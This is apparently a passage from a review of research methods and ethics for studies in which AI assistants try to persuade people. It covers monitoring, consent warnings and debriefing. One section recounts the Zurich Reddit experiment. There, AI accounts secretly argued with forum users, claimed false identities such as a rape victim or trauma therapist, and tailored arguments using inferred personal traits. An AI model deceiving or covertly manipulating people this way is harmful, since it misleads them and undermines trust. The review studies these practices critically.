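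Live monitoring deals with sudden harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the team. Participants used it only for technical problems, which offers some reassurance about acute distress but little about slow manipulation, because people who don't notice an influence won't report it. Velez and colleagues used automatic alerts for sensitive or unsafe exchanges, a practical necessity with over 200,000 conversations. A long study also needs to watch for trends that no single conversation would reveal, such as a steady rise in someone's reliance on the AI.

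Monitoring can also distort the results. People who know that researchers may read their chats may confide less, so a study of attachment could underestimate how attached they would become without monitoring.

A stopping rule sets in advance the conditions for ending one person's exposure or the whole trial. For example, researchers might switch someone to the unmodified assistant after two weeks of sharply rising distress. They should keep surveying that person and analyse the answers with those of the group the person was originally assigned to. Otherwise they would exclude the people harmed most and conclude that the influence was harmless. A rule for the whole trial works best if someone outside the team checks the interim data, since researchers who keep looking at the main outcome may be tempted to stop when the results suit them.

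### What a warning does to the result

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss housing or another political topic with a model that tried to change their views. Beforehand, some read a paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). It had no significant effect on their trust in generative AI.

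In one of the two studies, some participants also learned which side the model would argue. This made no detectable difference, although each warning's estimated effect had a margin of error of more than 3 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers who try to keep the aim secret by mentioning persuasion only in general terms may already have lost much of the effect they hoped to preserve.

The 48% figure is less certain than its range suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warning removed 2.06 points, while the average shift without a warning was 8.42. That would be a reduction of about a quarter, though the two averages weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.42 points may have been regression to the mean, because the model usually argued against people's starting views. A warning can't reduce regression to the mean, so it may have removed more than a quarter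 of the persuasion itself.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more pointed message. ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was told to remain truthful, so this was persuasion, not manipulation. The strongest message said that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and showed OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. It reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

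People who saw that message also wrote more and argued back more, so transcripts from warned participants may contain more resistance than ordinary conversations do. But researchers rarely tell participants in a consent form that the assistant favours the other party, so the milder warning is a better guide to how a consent form might affect them.

In a trial with consent, the treated and control groups usually read the same form. Comparing them doesn't remove the effect of the form's warning, because the warning weakens the influence on the treated group. If the consent form in the eight-week experiment reduced persuasion by between a quarter and a half, the hidden effect without it would have been roughly 0.045 to 0.065 SD instead of 0.034, which is still small. The true correction may be smaller, since participants read the form weeks before the influence began, while the experimental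 warnings came just before the conversation. People may also trust a university's assistant more than a company's, in which case the experiment would overstate the effect of a company's assistant.

Researchers could measure part of this error without withholding anything. At the end of a trial, just before an openly persuasive conversation, they could remind a random half of participants what the consent form said. If the reminder cut an effect of 0.36 SD by 48%, detecting the difference would take about 520 people per group. Detecting the same percentage cut in a hidden effect of 0.034 SD would take nearly 59,000 per group.

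### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A team linked to the University of Zurich avoided alerting participants by not asking for their consent. Its AI accounts argued with users of r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their views. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from the AI accounts. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model ranked them to select one. In one condition, models also guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal or professional identity it could not have had. One account posed as a Black man opposed to Black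 Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) gives the main result, that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing views. Reddit banned the accounts, and its top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the results would not be published. The moderators reported that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

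Responsibility remained in dispute. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a university ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in 2024 and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to obey Reddit's rules. The university said the lead researcher left that September and started the experiment only afterwards.

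The researchers argued that the forum's users had asked to hear opposing views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had checked every comment by hand for harm. They later apologised. In its first response to the moderators, the university called the risks minimal and the insights important.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had harmed the forum itself, since members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators also complained that the team had introduced personalisation without a new ethical review.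 They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum instead of its live users.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that a study might go ahead without prior consent if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. She said researchers should then inform people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, and she thought the study probably didn't count as low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

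The feasibility argument has some merit, because users who knew they were talking to an AI would have reacted differently. But it doesn't explain why the team couldn't ask the moderators, or why an AI had to pose as a rape victim. Checking comments by hand was little protection if the checkers didn't regard such claims as harmful. Researchers can also compare AI and human persuaders by testing them on consenting participants who don't know which kind they have, as the expert-persuader study did. That is a weaker test of how people behave in a real forum, but a better one than OpenAI's simulation, in which nobody changed their mind.

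The Zurich design would have been a poor test of slow influence in any case. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so very few discussions received more than one. The team had not surveyed users' opinions before commenting and could not follow those users for months afterwards. Researchers need participants' cooperation to survey them repeatedly, so they have a practical reason to seek consent as well as an ethical one.

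### Whether debriefing undoes the change

In a debrief, researchers explain the study to participants afterwards, including anything they concealed. Ethics committees often rely on debriefing to repair the effects of deception, but a standard debrief can fail. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment with false information about COVID-19. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who saw the false information than among those who saw unrelated content. It was still 8.4 points higher among people who read a standard debrief before answering, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

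Clayton and colleagues then tried giving participants a detailed fact-check immediately after measuring the outcome, and made them click to affirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments, this raised the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debrief had no detectable effect. Some participants may just have repeated what they had affirmed, and Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and lasting.

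Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, showed readers of an Irish news site invented stories about COVID-19 and then debriefed them in detail. A week later, false beliefs and false memories about those stories had declined among the 1,547 people in the follow-up. Ordinary forgetting may explain part of the decline, because everyone was debriefed for ethical reasons, which left no comparison group. The follow-up also included only 37% of the original sample, perhaps those who had taken the debrief most seriously.

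People may keep an opinion even after accepting that the evidence they based it on was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* used invented case studies of two firefighters to suggest that risk-takers do better at the job. In earlier experiments, people had kept their opinions on this question even after learning that the evidence was made up.

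A debrief can also collect data. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), interviewers recorded how participants understood the chatbot, then revealed its strategies in stages and let people withdraw their data. Researchers should report withdrawals separately for each group. If the people the assistant influenced most are also the angriest and the most likely to withdraw, the remaining data will understate the effect.

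### Ending a study that lasted months

In an eight-week trial, some exposures are two months old by the debrief, so researchers can't correct them within minutes. There may also be no false claim to correct, only dozens of one-sided remarks that the person barely remembers. One solution is to show participants the passages in which their assistant pushed its view, next to the arguments it left out. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, these passages would have averaged only about 120 words per person.

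The debrief may also come just as people lose access to the assistant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about the conversations ending jumped at that point. Someone who has confided in an assistant for three months may be hurt to learn that it had a hidden aim. Kirk and colleagues held weekly debriefs with educational resources, and at the end they explained the research and offered resources on relationships with AI. About 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but that doesn't show how they felt two weeks later. Researchers could announce the final date early, reduce the sessions gradually and contact people again afterwards. However, weekly material about the risks of AI would act as a repeated warning.

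Only a later survey can show whether the change has faded or has come back through a sleeper effect. A month after debriefing, researchers could run an equivalence test on the difference between the treated and control groups. With a margin of 0.10 SD, this would take about 475 people per group, before allowing for dropout, if earlier answers correlate at 0.85 with later ones. If the test doesn't rule out a difference larger than the margin, researchers should send a second correction.

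For a low-stakes topic, an ethics committee might let researchers delay the debrief by a month for a random half of participants. Comparing the two halves would show how much the debrief reduces the persuasion effect beyond its ordinary fading. When the topic is health or money, the risk of leaving people misled for another month is too high, and everyone should get the debrief immediately.

The follow-up survey that Velez and colleagues cancelled could have served as this check, since a few people's views can change a lot even when the average effect is small. In one of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% in a single conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction. Researchers can't tell from one person's ratings how much of a shift the assistant caused, but they could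 easily offer a second conversation to everyone whose views moved that far.
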